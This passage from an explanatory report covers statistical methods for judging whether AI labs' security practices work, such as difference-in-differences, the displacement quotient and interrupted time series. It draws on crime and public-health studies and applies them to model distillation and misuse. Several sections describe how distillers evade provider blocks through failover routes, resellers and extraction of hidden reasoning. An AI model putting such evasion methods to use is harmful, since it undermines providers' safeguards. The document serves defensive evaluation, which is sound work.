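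Bi and Khanna included the plants of firms that had stayed out of the programme. In *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (2012), they found that releases fell significantly faster at participating plants. The effect was weaker when they counted every plant of a joining firm as a participant, as one would expect if the programme worked mainly where a plant had made its own commitment. In the data for their 2008 draft, 1,268 joining firms owned 5,832 plants, but only 1,033 of those plants had committed. Counting all 5,832 as participants would dilute the effect with thousands of uncommitted plants.

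The 2008 draft estimated that the annual rate of reduction was 35% higher at participating plants. If other plants were cutting 10% a year, participants would have been cutting 13.5%. Plants that joined in 1991 made the largest reductions, while those that joined later did no better than plants that never joined. The programme may have worked best on the most eager companies. Or this could be selection again, since the EPA invited the 600 largest polluters first, and they had the most to cut and the most bad publicity to overcome.

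Other rules also required cuts in some of the same chemicals. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, required companies to phase out two of the 17 by 1996. Those two made up about 14% of releases in 1988 and fell by 86% during the programme, compared with 40% for the other fifteen. They account for about 12 percentage points of the overall fall of roughly 46%, or about a quarter of it, and companies would have had to make most of that cut anyway.

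The programme probably had some effect on the plants that committed early, but far less than the EPA's headline figures imply. Economists had compulsory pollution reports from thousands of plants, going back three years before the launch, but could not settle whether the programme had any effect, and nobody has comparable records for AI labs.

### When earlier adopters become the comparison group

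A practice should be easier to evaluate when companies adopt it at different dates, because the effect of an event that affects everyone at once cannot then be mistaken for the effect of the practice. But staggered adoption causes its own problem, which economists fully recognised only in the late 2010s.

The usual approach is a regression with a term for each company, a term for each period and a term for whether the company has adopted the practice. Romanosky and colleagues used such a model for the state disclosure laws. *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing* (Goodman-Bacon, 2021) showed that the estimate from this kind of model is a weighted average of every possible comparison between two groups over two periods. Some of these comparisons use early adopters as the comparison group for later adopters.

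In a hypothetical case, two groups of labs each start with 100 incidents, and both would stay at 100 without the code. The code's effect grows as the labs get better at carrying it out.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopters (sign before period 2) | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Late adopters (sign before period 3) | 100 | 100 | 90 |

In period 2 the late adopters have not yet signed, so they are a fair comparison group:

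effect = (90 − 100) − (100 − 100) = −10

In period 3 the late adopters sign and their incidents fall by 10. The early adopters' incidents fall by 20 in the same period, because their measures are still improving. If they serve as the comparison group, the result is

effect = (90 − 100) − (70 − 90) = −10 + 20 = +10

The code appears to have caused 10 extra incidents, although it reduced incidents in both groups. The regression weights the two comparisons equally here, so its estimate is the average of −10 and +10, which is zero. The true average effect is about −17, the mean of −10 and −30 for the early adopters and −10 for the late adopters.

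Goodman-Bacon's result shows that the regression has a causal meaning only if the groups would have followed parallel trends without the code and the code's effect stays constant over time. If the early adopters' incidents had fallen to 90 and stayed there, both comparisons would have given −10. If the effect fades, the error is in the opposite direction, and the second comparison overstates the code's effect. For example, if early adopters fall to 80 and then climb back to 95 while late adopters fall from 100 to 80 in the last period, the second comparison gives −20 − 15 = −35, although the code's real effect on the late adopters was −20.

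The disclosure law study may have this problem, because the effect Romanosky and colleagues found seems to have changed with time since adoption. Their average estimate could be too high or too low.

### Comparing each group with labs that have not adopted

Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, avoid the problem by never using earlier adopters as a comparison group. They put companies into groups by adoption date and estimate a separate effect for each group in each period:

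effect = change in the group − change in companies that have not adopted

Both changes are measured from the last period before the group adopted to the period being evaluated. The comparison group can be companies that never adopt or, if every company eventually does, companies that have not yet adopted. CRAN's *Introduction to DiD with Multiple Time*, a guide to software for the method, classes both as good comparisons and companies that have already adopted as a bad one.

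If the invented case also includes a third group that never signs and stays at 100, the method correctly gives −10 and −30 for the early adopters and −10 for the late ones. Without that group, it can still use the late adopters as a comparison in period 2, but it gives no estimate for period 3, because everyone has signed by then and the data contain no group to compare them with.

Evaluators can then average the separate effects by adoption group, to see whether early signers gained more than late ones, or by calendar period, to see whether the code worked better in some years than in others.

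*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of these methods, explains that averaging by time since adoption produces an event-study plot. The horizontal axis shows the number of periods before or after each company adopted. The vertical axis shows the estimated difference from the comparison group, with the last period before adoption set to zero. In the invented case, the plot would be at zero before adoption, −10 in the period of adoption and −30 one period later.

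The points before adoption are the most useful for finding errors. If they slope downwards, the signers were already improving faster than the others, as the companies in the 33/50 programme may have been. If the fall begins a period early, companies probably started work before they signed. The lab that had 4 incidents in most years and 8 just before signing would be at −4 in every earlier year, at zero in the bad year and at −4 again afterwards, which would clearly show that it had only gone back to normal. But if two measures arrived together, the plot would show one clean drop, with no sign that there were two possible causes.

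A placebo date tests the same thing with a single number. The evaluator pretends that the code began two years earlier than it did and repeats the calculation using only data from before the real date. The code did not exist yet, so any large effect must come from something else. Callaway and Sant'Anna call parallel trends "fundamentally untestable", but they offer a formal test of whether the trends were parallel in earlier periods.

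They tried their method on US minimum wages between 2001 and 2007, when states raised their minimums at different dates and the federal minimum did not change. A conventional regression had shown no harm to teenage employment. Using their method, they found that employment fell, but the data failed the test for parallel trends before the increases, and they warned readers to interpret the result with care.

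Passing a placebo test may mean little when the dataset is small. With counts as low as those in the earlier invented example of a signed code, the test could easily miss a false effect of 40%, which is as large as the effect the evaluator was trying to measure.

The method also assumes that companies keep the policies they adopt, which several AI labs have not done. A lab that drops a policy is no longer an adopter, but it is a poor example of a lab that never adopted one, because it may keep much of the security it built while the policy was in place.

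### What the dates of AI codes allow

Companies signed the White House commitments at staggered dates, seven in July 2023, eight in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. The September group could serve as a comparison for the July group, but only for the two months between their signings. After that, Apple was the only signatory still to come. It signed after launching its Apple Intelligence product and had by far the lowest score in Wang and colleagues' study, so its behavior is weak evidence of how OpenAI or Google would have behaved without the commitments.

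Seven of the sixteen original Seoul signatories, including Mistral AI, had not signed the White House commitments. In May 2024 they made almost the same promise about model weights, so they are a clean comparison with the July 2023 White House signers only for the ten months in between.

The two publicly known leaks of weights show what this comparison is worth. Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, four months before Meta signed, and Mistral's model leaked in January 2024, four months before Mistral signed at Seoul. In the ten months before and after July 2023, the White House group therefore went from one known leak to none, and the seven other companies went from none to one:

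effect = (0 − 1) − (1 − 0) = −2

By this calculation, the commitments prevented two leaks. The result depends entirely on two events and would disappear if each had happened a few months earlier or later.

Some developers, such as DeepSeek, signed neither the White House nor the original Seoul commitments. DeepSeek is a poor comparison for weight theft because it publishes the weights of its main models, which leaves little reason to steal them. It is a worse comparison for distillation because Anthropic accuses it, among others, of using distillation to steal from its models.

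Synthetic control, which Kesari used for the disclosure laws, tries to build a better comparison by mixing several companies. In an invented example, a lab has 12, 15 and 18 incidents in the three years before it signs a code. Two non-signers have 4, 5 and 6, and 20, 25 and 30. An equal mix of the two gives 12, 15 and 18, which matches the signer exactly. In the next year the non-signers have 7 and 33 incidents, and the signer has 14:

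expected incidents = 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 33 = 20

incidents prevented = 20 − 14 = 6

The method works well when there are many possible comparisons and a long record, but AI has neither. The weights in the mix normally have to be positive and add up to one, so if OpenAI has more incidents than any non-signer, no mix of non-signers can match it. With only three earlier years and a handful of companies, a mix may also fit closely by chance and then predict badly.

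A synthetic control with six comparison companies also can't reach statistical significance at the usual 5% level. Evaluators usually test the result by treating each comparison company as if it had signed and checking whether the real signer's result stands out. Six comparison companies give seven results, so even if the real signer's is the most extreme, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 7, or 14%. Reaching 5% takes at least 19 comparison companies, and there may not be 19 frontier developers in the world that have signed nothing.

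Labs could get better evidence on misuse by staggering adoption among their own customers. A lab planning stricter identity checks could draw lots to decide which customers face them first and use those still waiting as the comparison group. The order would then not depend on a recent rise in misuse or on a customer's own caution. This would measure the effect of the check, not of the code that recommended it, and it would not work for theft of weights, which a lab can't divide into many separate targets. It could also mislead if fraudsters who failed the new checks moved to accounts that did not have them yet, because incidents in the comparison group would rise and make the checks look more effective than they were.

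## Whether attacks are prevented or moved elsewhere

Criminologists use the term displacement when attackers move to another target, method, place or time because someone has protected the first. For example, fraudsters who fail a new identity check may open an account somewhere else. A lab can then record a real fall in incidents while the public is little safer. Displacement also makes many before-and-after comparisons unreliable, because attackers often turn next to companies that did not adopt the practice.

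The opposite effect, called diffusion of benefits, is a fall in attacks on unprotected targets near the protected ones. If a few houses on a street have alarms and burglars don't know which, they may avoid the whole street.

Researchers who study ordinary crime mostly find that preventing it in one place moves only a limited amount elsewhere, while those who study distillation describe attackers who replace every account they lose. Both groups can be right, because an AI company can send its requests by another route much more easily than a car thief can change methods.

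### How attackers can move

Most of the AI evidence concerns distillation and comes from two American documents published in 2026. *Adversarial Distillation* is a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* is a joint advisory that three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued in September. Together they give examples of each kind of displacement, though some show only that attackers could move, not that they did.

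- **Target.** The attacker goes after someone else's model. The advisory says Chinese companies distilled versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, so a company that Anthropic shuts out already knows how to use three other providers.
- **Method.** The attacker goes after the same model in a different way. For example, distillers use specially written prompts to extract a model's hidden reasoning.
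- **Place.** The attacker reaches the same model through another company. CNAS gives the example of querying GPT-5.5 through OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon.
- **Time.** The attacker waits for a better moment. CNAS warns that slow changes in policy leave predictable windows for attackers to study and exploit.
- **Offender.** Someone else takes over. CNAS reports that resellers of banned access dissolve and reappear faster than providers can close their accounts, although outsiders may not know whether a new reseller has new owners.

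Resellers also provide the closest AI example of diffusion. Some of the accounts Alibaba used carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi too, so closing them to stop Alibaba would have interrupted all three companies, at least until the reseller replaced the accounts.

### What crime research found

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made a particular crime harder to commit. Across 574 observations in those evaluations, they found that crime had moved elsewhere (displacement) in 26% and had also fallen beyond the project's target (diffusion of benefits) in 27%. Where displacement occurred, it was on average smaller than the gain from the project.

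According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, two reviewers independently recorded whether the evidence in each case was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. The Center warns readers to treat the percentages as a general guide. The test is loose and can err in either direction. If a project prevents 50 burglaries on one estate, the drop is obvious in the figures, but an evaluator could easily miss the same 50 burglaries if the burglars spread them over a whole city.

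Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) reached a similar conclusion in a later review of police operations in small areas, *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*. They judged displacement "far from inevitable" and diffusion of benefits more likely.

These findings are a good reason not to assume that every blocked attack happens somewhere else. They are weaker evidence about AI, because ordinary offenders often don't move to new targets for reasons that don't apply to a well-funded company. A burglar, for example, knows certain streets and locks, and learning new ones takes time and adds risk.

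### Car immobilisers

An immobiliser blocks a car's electrical circuits unless the key is in the ignition, which stops thieves from hot-wiring it. The European Union required one in every new passenger car from October 1998. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998.

In *The Engine Immobilizer*, van Ours and Vollaard (2013) used this rule to measure both protection and displacement. They studied 24 car models using records of cars stolen in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008. Whether a car had an immobilizer depended mainly on when it was built, so careful owners could not distort the result by choosing better protection, the way companies can distort an evaluation by choosing to sign a code. They compared theft rates for cars with and without the device, controlling for model, age, year of manufacture and calendar year.

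The researchers first estimated that the device lowered a car's theft rate by 72%. But some thieves who could no longer start new cars had probably turned to older ones, which would raise the theft rate in the comparison group and exaggerate the device's effect. So the researchers separately estimated how thefts of unprotected cars changed once protected versions of the same model were on the road. Those thefts rose by 26%, and the estimated effect of the device shrank to 46%. This suggests that about a third of the original reduction was displacement, but the displacement estimate is imprecise and significant only at the 10% level.

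Those percentages are coefficients from an equation in logarithms, which approximate percentage changes well only when they are small. The exact figures are a 51% fall instead of 72% (e^−0.72 = 0.49), a 30% rise instead of 26%, and a 37% fall instead of 46%. *The engine immobiliser* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2016), the published version, puts the fall at 40% after allowing for displacement. It also calculates that preventing one theft requires fitting the device to 34 cars at €50 each. The total of €1,700 is well below the €5,000 or more that the working paper cites as the cost of a stolen car.

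The device's effect also depended on the type of thief. It reduced thefts of cheap cars about twice as much as thefts of other cars, and for executive cars the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Police investigators similarly said it worked best against people who wanted an easy car for joyriding or getting home, and less well against professionals who stole to sell. An AI lab's safeguards will probably also deter casual attackers first, so incidents could fall sharply while the most dangerous ones continue.

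Some thieves switched to taking keys from showrooms, homes and jackets in restaurants, or to hauling cars away on flatbed trucks. Only a minority seem to have done this. Thieves took about ten years to find a way to disable the device by reprogramming the car's electronics. The researchers also checked for a shift to motorcycles, but motorcycle thefts had been falling since at least 1995.

Because the law required an immobiliser in every new car, the supply of unprotected cars shrank each year as owners scrapped old ones. Van Ours and Vollaard warn that thieves would have easy targets for longer where the device was optional. In the United States, which did not require it, only about a third of cars had one by 2010, compared with almost 90% in the Netherlands. A voluntary code that some AI labs sign and others ignore also leaves attackers with easy targets.

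### The weighted displacement quotient

Evaluators can measure displacement with the weighted displacement quotient, a formula that the criminologists Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson introduced in 2003. It uses a protected group (A), a group that attacks might move to (B), and a control group (C) that neither the protection nor the displaced attackers should affect.

quotient = change in B/C ÷ change in A/C

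In an invented example, A is a group of labs that adopt stricter identity checks, B is a group of similar labs that do not, and C is a group of providers whose models the same attackers have no use for. Their incidents are:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A, protected labs | 200 | 100 |
| B, where attacks might go | 100 | 150 |
| C, control | 100 | 100 |

change in B/C = 150/100 − 100/100 = +0.5

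change in A/C = 100/100 − 200/100 = −1.0

quotient = 0.5 ÷ −1.0 = −0.5

A quotient of −0.5 means that half the gain moved to the other labs, since the protected labs had 100 fewer incidents but the others had 50 more. At zero, none of the gain has moved, at −1 all of it has, and below −1 the measure has caused more incidents than it prevented. A positive quotient means diffusion. For example, if B had fallen to 80, the quotient would be −0.2 ÷ −1.0 = +0.2. The formula makes sense only if incidents in A fell relative to C, since otherwise there is no gain to displace.

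Dividing by C removes changes that affect everyone. If attacks had also grown by a fifth in all three groups, the "after" figures would be 120, 180 and 120, and the quotient would still be −0.5.

Now suppose the evaluator has no group C and uses difference-in-differences with B as the comparison group. B looks like the natural choice, since it consists of similar labs that did not adopt the checks:

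relative effect = (100 ÷ 200) ÷ (150 ÷ 100) = 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 0.33

A's incidents fell by 50%, and incidents in A and B together fell from 300 to 250, or 17%, but the evaluator would report that the checks cut incidents by 67%. The lab's shareholders may care about the 50%, but a government deciding whether to recommend the checks to everyone needs the 17%. The 67% is wrong for both, and the error grows as more attackers move. Diffusion causes the opposite error. If B had fallen to 80, the same method would give 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.63, a fall of only 37%, because the unprotected labs shared some of the benefit.

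The quotient can fail in practice because attackers tend to move to places that notice less. Suppose that A and C detect 60% of their incidents and B detects 20%, with no change over time. A's recorded incidents go from 120 to 60, B's from 20 to 30, and C's stay at 60:

quotient = (30/60 − 20/60) ÷ (60/60 − 120/60) = 0.17 ÷ −1.0 = −0.17

Attacks that moved elsewhere still offset half the gain, but judging by the records, they would seem to offset only a sixth. If attackers moved somewhere with no detection, the quotient would be zero and the security measure would look like a complete success.

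A rise in B could also easily be due to chance when there are few incidents. With a tenth as many incidents, B would rise from 10 to 15. The standard error of that change is √(10 + 15) = 5, as large as the change itself.

There may be no suitable group C for frontier labs. The control group has to face the same trends as the protected labs but not attract the attackers those labs turn away. The agencies' advisory names models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI as targets, which leaves few comparable American providers.

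### Switching routes when a provider blocks one

The advisory's most relevant claim is that distillers use "automated failover between pathways during blocking attempts", meaning that their software switches to another route when a provider blocks the current one. The routes include the developers' own interfaces, cloud companies that host the same models, and aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one connection and hide details of the user. Distillers also buy from unauthorised resellers, known in China as "transfer stations". A car thief who changed methods needed new tools and took more risk, and this kind of difficulty is the main reason displacement stays small in ordinary crime. A distiller who has set up several routes can switch between them with almost no effort or money.

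This is good evidence that distillers prepare for blocks, but it doesn't show how much of their traffic gets through after one. To measure that, an evaluator would need the number of requests on each route before and after a block, but the advisory's public case is about who the distillers are and how they work.

Distilling from several providers does not by itself show displacement. The advisory lists twelve models from four American companies that DeepSeek distilled, and says that the Chinese companies try to extract the best capabilities of each model. A developer might use one model for coding examples and another for writing, whether or not anyone had blocked it. To show displacement, the agencies would need evidence that DeepSeek used Gemini more, for example, because Anthropic had blocked its access.

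An evaluator also can't tell from the advisory's dates which provider DeepSeek turned to first. The advisory says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled a list of models to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but R1 came out in early 2025, before either of those models existed. DeepSeek may have used them for later work, and the agencies may have combined several campaigns in one sentence.

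OpenAI made similar claims seven months earlier in *Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI*, a memo it sent to the House select committee on China on 12 February 2026. According to the Taipei Times (2026), the memo suggested that OpenAI's efforts to block distillation had not ended it. The memo said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached OpenAI's models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from, and that networks of unauthorised resellers were also evading the company's controls. CNAS adds that OpenAI saw evasion methods change in response to its new protections, which is closer to evidence of displacement. But these are a company's claims about its competitors, and even if some distillation continued, it may have fallen sharply or not at all.

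The evidence suggests that one lab's security against distillation is worth something even when other labs are less protected, because distillers don't always move to the weakest provider. A developer that wants Claude's coding ability gains less from a poorly guarded model that codes badly, so a lab with an unusually good model can't rely on attackers going elsewhere and still benefits from its own defences. A fraudster who wants a convincing fake bank message can use almost any model. Weak safeguards at one provider therefore undermine other providers' defences more in the case of misuse, where FAR.AI's tests found large gaps between providers.

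### Tracking a campaign across companies

CNAS explains why no single company can measure whether attacks have moved elsewhere. A developer sees the requests sent to its own service. If a distiller uses the same model through a cloud company, the requests go to that company, which may have promised its customers not to share their prompts with the developer. Aggregators know who the user is but have no duty to tell anyone. A developer that closes a campaign's accounts on its own service may therefore record a drop in requests even if they have only moved to a partner's service.

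The prompts are harder to disguise because the model has to read them to answer. CNAS proposes that companies share hashes of suspicious prompts. These short codes, computed from the text, let two companies check for a match without showing each other what the customer wrote. Companies could share them through the Frontier Model Forum's existing exchange of warnings. If Anthropic blocked a campaign on Monday and Google began receiving matching prompts on Tuesday, the two companies would have direct evidence of displacement and a rough count of the requests that moved.

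Distillers could defeat exact matching by rewording each prompt. An evaluator would also have to check whether Google had received the same prompts the week before, because a campaign that used both companies from the start hasn't moved. Still, tracing a known campaign doesn't require a control group, the part of the quotient that AI labs are least able to supply.

### Conversation logs and downloaded models

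Some displacement would leave no trace at any provider. Transfer stations, which resell access by forwarding customers' requests, can in principle see both the prompts and the answers. They could keep their ordinary customers' conversations and sell them to a developer as training data. The developer would get a model's answers without sending any requests, and the provider would see only people asking for help with code or translations. CNAS establishes that resellers have the opportunity to do this, but not that any of them sell logs. Until someone documents a sale, evaluators should watch for such sales but not count them as a route that distillers are known to use.

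CNAS notes that once one Chinese company has distilled an American model, others can distil from the Chinese model freely. Suppose an American lab stops five of six distillers, but the sixth publishes its model. The other five could still obtain much of what they wanted, later and probably in a weaker form, while the American lab would record a five-sixths fall in the number of distillers.

Protecting one asset may push attackers towards another. A lab that secures its weights perfectly can still have its models distilled, and blocking distillation could make espionage more attractive. Toner (2026), in written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, argued that distillation clearly helps Chinese developers but that several other factors, both legitimate and illegitimate, are at least as important to their progress. If she is right, a developer that loses access to American models' answers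 has other ways to catch up, including legal ones such as better research of its own. An evaluator who judged a safeguard by whether Chinese models stopped improving would mostly be measuring those other factors.

Misuse can move to open-weight models, which lack a provider's filters. The Frontier Model Forum warns in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), as Anthropic does, that distilled copies may lack the original's safety measures. Banned fraudsters could therefore switch to a copy, though the warning isn't evidence that any have. Nobody can count requests to a model on a private machine, so the quotient would show no displacement even if every banned fraudster had switched. Researchers might learn more by examining scam messages or malicious software and estimating what share came from open models.

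### When moving attackers still helps

A displaced attack can be less harmful than the original. In an invented example, fraudsters make 100 attempts a month with a lab's model, and 20% succeed at an average cost to victims of $5,000:

100 × 0.20 × $5,000 = $100,000

The lab adds a safeguard. Forty attempts continue as before, 20 fraudsters give up, and 40 move to a weaker open-weight model whose messages are less convincing, so only 10% succeed:

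remaining = 40 × 0.20 × $5,000 = $40,000

moved = 40 × 0.10 × $5,000 = $20,000

total = $60,000

Two-thirds of the attempts that left the lab went to the other model, so the quotient would be −0.67 if calculated from the number of attempts. But losses fell by $60,000 at the lab and rose by only $20,000 elsewhere, so displacement offset a third of the reduction. Total attempts fell by 20% and total losses by 40%. An evaluator who counts only attacks would undervalue a safeguard that pushes people onto less effective tools.

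Higher costs help in the same way. CNAS found that one large reseller, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses, so bans haven't put it out of business, but they do add a cost that it or its customers must pay. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reseller pays $20 for an account that lasts 2,000 requests, or one cent per request. If better detection closes accounts after 500 requests, the cost rises to four cents per request, and a campaign of 10 million requests costs $400,000 instead of $100,000. A company training a frontier model would probably still pay, but a smaller developer might make fewer requests or stop.

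Delaying attackers is useful because AI models go out of date. If a model is worth copying for six months before a better one replaces it, a safeguard that delays distillers by two months removes a third of the time they had to profit from it. No AI safeguard could promise anything close to the ten years that immobilisers gave Dutch car owners, but a few months may still matter. Delay also gives defenders time, for instance to repair software before criminals have a model that can find its weaknesses.

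The advisory recommends that companies subtly alter their answers when they suspect distillation, so that the stolen data is worth less. This defence might produce diffusion. Van Ours and Vollaard describe research on hidden car security, which tends to protect other people's cars as well because thieves can't tell which ones have it. Similarly, if distillers couldn't tell which answers a company had altered, they might trust every provider's answers less, including those of labs that altered nothing. However, the advisory also says that distillers run quality checks to detect altered answers. If the checks work, the defence is no longer hidden, and distillers can move to a provider that doesn't use it.

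Displacement can also make things worse. A lab that bans someone for asking about dangerous pathogens can no longer read that person's new requests, link them to other accounts or warn the authorities about them. The person can instead run an open model on a private computer and ask it as often as they like, with no risk of being banned. Whether the ban reduces the danger then depends on how much less useful the open model is, and that gap shrinks each time a developer releases a stronger open model.

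## Seasons, model releases and other market changes

The number of attacks on an AI lab can rise or fall without any change in its security. Attackers are busier in some weeks than in others, and a lab attracts more of them when it releases a better model, cuts its prices or gains users. If one of these changes happens at about the time a lab adopts a safeguard, a simple count of incidents can't separate its effect from the safeguard's. Public health researchers handle this problem with interrupted time series, which compare incidents after an event with the number expected from the earlier trend.

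### Why attacks rise and fall

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If Anthropic had also tightened the protection of its older models that day, distillation of those models would have fallen by almost half, and the safeguard would have looked like the cause. Anthropic did not say whether MiniMax's total traffic changed, so MiniMax may have been sending as many requests as before.

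Anthropic found that the distillation campaign's timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. A developer that distils Claude to train its own model needs fewer of Claude's answers after training ends, so its requests could drop sharply even if nobody blocked them.

Prices and user numbers also affect theft and misuse. If a provider halves its price per request, a distiller can collect twice as many answers on the same budget. If a provider doubles its customers, some of the new ones will probably be fraudsters. More capable models attract more distillers and may make each fraud or cyberattack more likely to succeed.

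Access rules can also change the number of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China, and it found that one reseller network mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers across more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. If a provider withdrew from another country, some of its honest customers there would probably turn to resellers, which would increase the number of fraudulent accounts.

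The calendar affects distillers and ordinary criminals differently. Teenagers who attack their gaming opponents have more time during school holidays, whereas staff at a company distilling a model may send fewer requests over Lunar New Year, which falls in January in some years and February in others.

### A release month before a safeguard

In an invented example, a lab receives 10,000 distillation requests in a normal month. In March it releases a new model, and requests double to 20,000. In April it introduces a safeguard that does nothing, and requests return to 10,000 because the excitement has passed:

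apparent effect = 10,000 ÷ 20,000 = 0.5, a 50% cut

effect compared with a normal month = 10,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1, no change

A model release can just as easily hide the effect of a safeguard that works. If the lab introduces a safeguard in the month of the release and it halves distillation, the lab will record 10,000 × 2 × 0.5 = 10,000 requests, the same as in the month before. Labs often release new safeguards along with new models, so this case may be common.

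A lab that has released several models can estimate the usual jump in requests from its earlier releases. But interest in a new model may take months to fade. If monthly requests fall from 20,000 to 16,000 to 13,000 after the release, a useless safeguard will seem to get better every month.

### The interrupted time series model

Evaluators can account for these changes together in one equation:

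ln(expected incidents) = ln(exposure) + a + b × month + c × after + d × months since adoption + calendar terms + market terms

Here "after" is 0 before the lab adopts the safeguard and 1 from then on. If c is −0.22, for example, incidents are about 20% lower than they would otherwise have been, because e^−0.22 ≈ 0.80.

- Exposure is the number of opportunities for an incident, such as users, requests or accounts. Including it removes the effect of a growing business.
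- The starting level is a, and b is the trend before adoption. If incidents were already falling by 3% a month, the model expects them to keep doing so and gives the safeguard no credit for it.
- The step, c, is the immediate change at adoption.
- The change of slope, d, is the gradual part of the effect. It is negative if the safeguard improves as engineers adjust it, and positive if attackers learn to get round it.
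- Calendar terms remove regular differences between months, with extra terms for holidays that move.
- Market terms remove the effect of model releases, price changes and new access rules.

The safeguard's estimated effect is in c and d. The other terms together predict the counterfactual.

*Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) demonstrates the method on Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. The data cover 59 months of hospital admissions for acute coronary events, with 600 to 1,100 admissions each month. Admissions fell by an estimated 11% or so after the ban, and adding calendar terms to the model changed that estimate by less than one percentage point. The final 95% interval was a fall of 5% to 16%. Few AI safeguards have such a clear starting date or so many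 incidents to count.

Their formula counts the months in the slope-change term from the start of the study, so c is the jump projected back to month zero. Counting those months from adoption, as above, makes c the jump at adoption.

Incident counts also tend to vary more than a Poisson model allows. *Can dual active ingredient Interceptor® G2 insecticide-treated net (ITN) replace indoor residual spraying (IRS) efficiently?*, a study of malaria in Côte d'Ivoire, found roughly 118 times the variation that model allows. Ignoring this would have made the standard errors about a tenth of their proper size. The researchers switched to a negative binomial model, which allows for the extra variation. Distillation comes in campaigns, so counts of it probably need the same kind of model.

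### Choosing the right exposure

If a lab's users grow from 2 million to 3 million and recorded frauds rise by 20%, from 200 to 240, the fraud rate falls from 100 to 80 per million users. The rate is the better guide to whether a safeguard worked.

A measure of exposure can mislead if the attackers or the safeguard affect it. Total requests are a poor measure for distillation, because they include the distillers' own requests. The number of accounts whose owners the lab has verified would be a better measure, provided the safeguard doesn't change how the lab verifies them.

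An obvious measure of exposure to weight theft is the number of staff who can open the files, but limiting that number is one of the practices in the codes. If a lab cut access from 1,000 people to 100 and attempted thefts by staff fell from 10 a year to 1, the rate would be 1 attempt per 100 people with access both before and after, so the limit would appear to have no effect in the model.

### Police action against paid denial-of-service attacks

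Some of the best evidence on how long a security measure works comes from police action against "booters", websites that sell denial-of-service attacks for as little as a few dollars a month. These attacks flood a victim's connection with traffic until it stops working. As with distillation, the sellers quickly replace what they lose, but outsiders can count the attacks.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used data from decoy machines that imitate the badly configured servers booters use to magnify their traffic, and the running totals of attacks that booters display on their own websites. The two datasets were only moderately correlated (0.47), but their large drops came at the same times.

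The researchers modelled weekly attacks on the decoy data from June 2016 to April 2019, using a trend, eleven monthly terms and a term for Easter. The model had no exposure term, so the trend had to account for growth in the number of customers. Attacks were growing by about 1% a week, or around two-thirds a year. A comparison of attacks a year before and a year after a police operation could easily have shown a rise, even if the operation had reduced attacks for months.

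The estimated Easter effect was close to zero, but leaving it out could distort year-on-year comparisons. Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF* reports that 21 countries took down 53 booter domains and sent over 75,000 warnings in April 2026. Easter fell on 5 April that year and on 20 April the year before, so comparing the same weeks of the two years would often mean comparing term time with school holidays.

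Five events coincided with significant falls below the expected number of attacks:

| Event | Fall | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hackers' forum, closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attacks, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
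| FBI seizes 15 booter domains, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

The researchers looked for periods when attacks dropped, added a term to the model for each, and then matched the drops to events. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise against this, because researchers who fit a model to drops they found in the data can mistake chance for an effect. Still, chance is unlikely to explain all five matches. The researchers listed about a dozen dated events in this period, so at most 36 of roughly 150 weeks came within three weeks after one. If the five drops had occurred at random, the probability that all of them landed in those weeks would be less than one in a thousand (0.24⁵). The size of each drop is less certain, because the researchers chose the start and end dates to fit it.

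Collier and colleagues concluded that court cases had no consistent effect, because the falls in attacks varied widely between countries and other events were disrupting the market at the time of the Mirai sentencing. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146%, probably in revenge against the Dutch police who had led it.

The most persuasive evidence in "Booting the Booters" compares attacks on the UK with attacks on the US. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts, shown only in the UK, warning people who searched for booters (paid denial-of-service attack services) that the attacks were illegal. The slope of the trend in attacks on the UK fell from 3.2 in 2017 to −0.1 during the campaign, while the slope for the US rose from 5.3 to 6.8. Growth in the UK resumed a few months after the adverts stopped. A seasonal effect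 or a change in the world market would probably have affected both countries.

### Two studies of the same takedown

Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, studied the FBI's December 2018 operation against booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks. They used traffic from two internet providers and an internet exchange to compare the 30 days before the operation with the 30 days after it, and did the same for 40 days, without adjusting for seasonal changes. Requests to the servers that booters use to magnify attacks fell sharply, but the number of systems under attack did not fall significantly.

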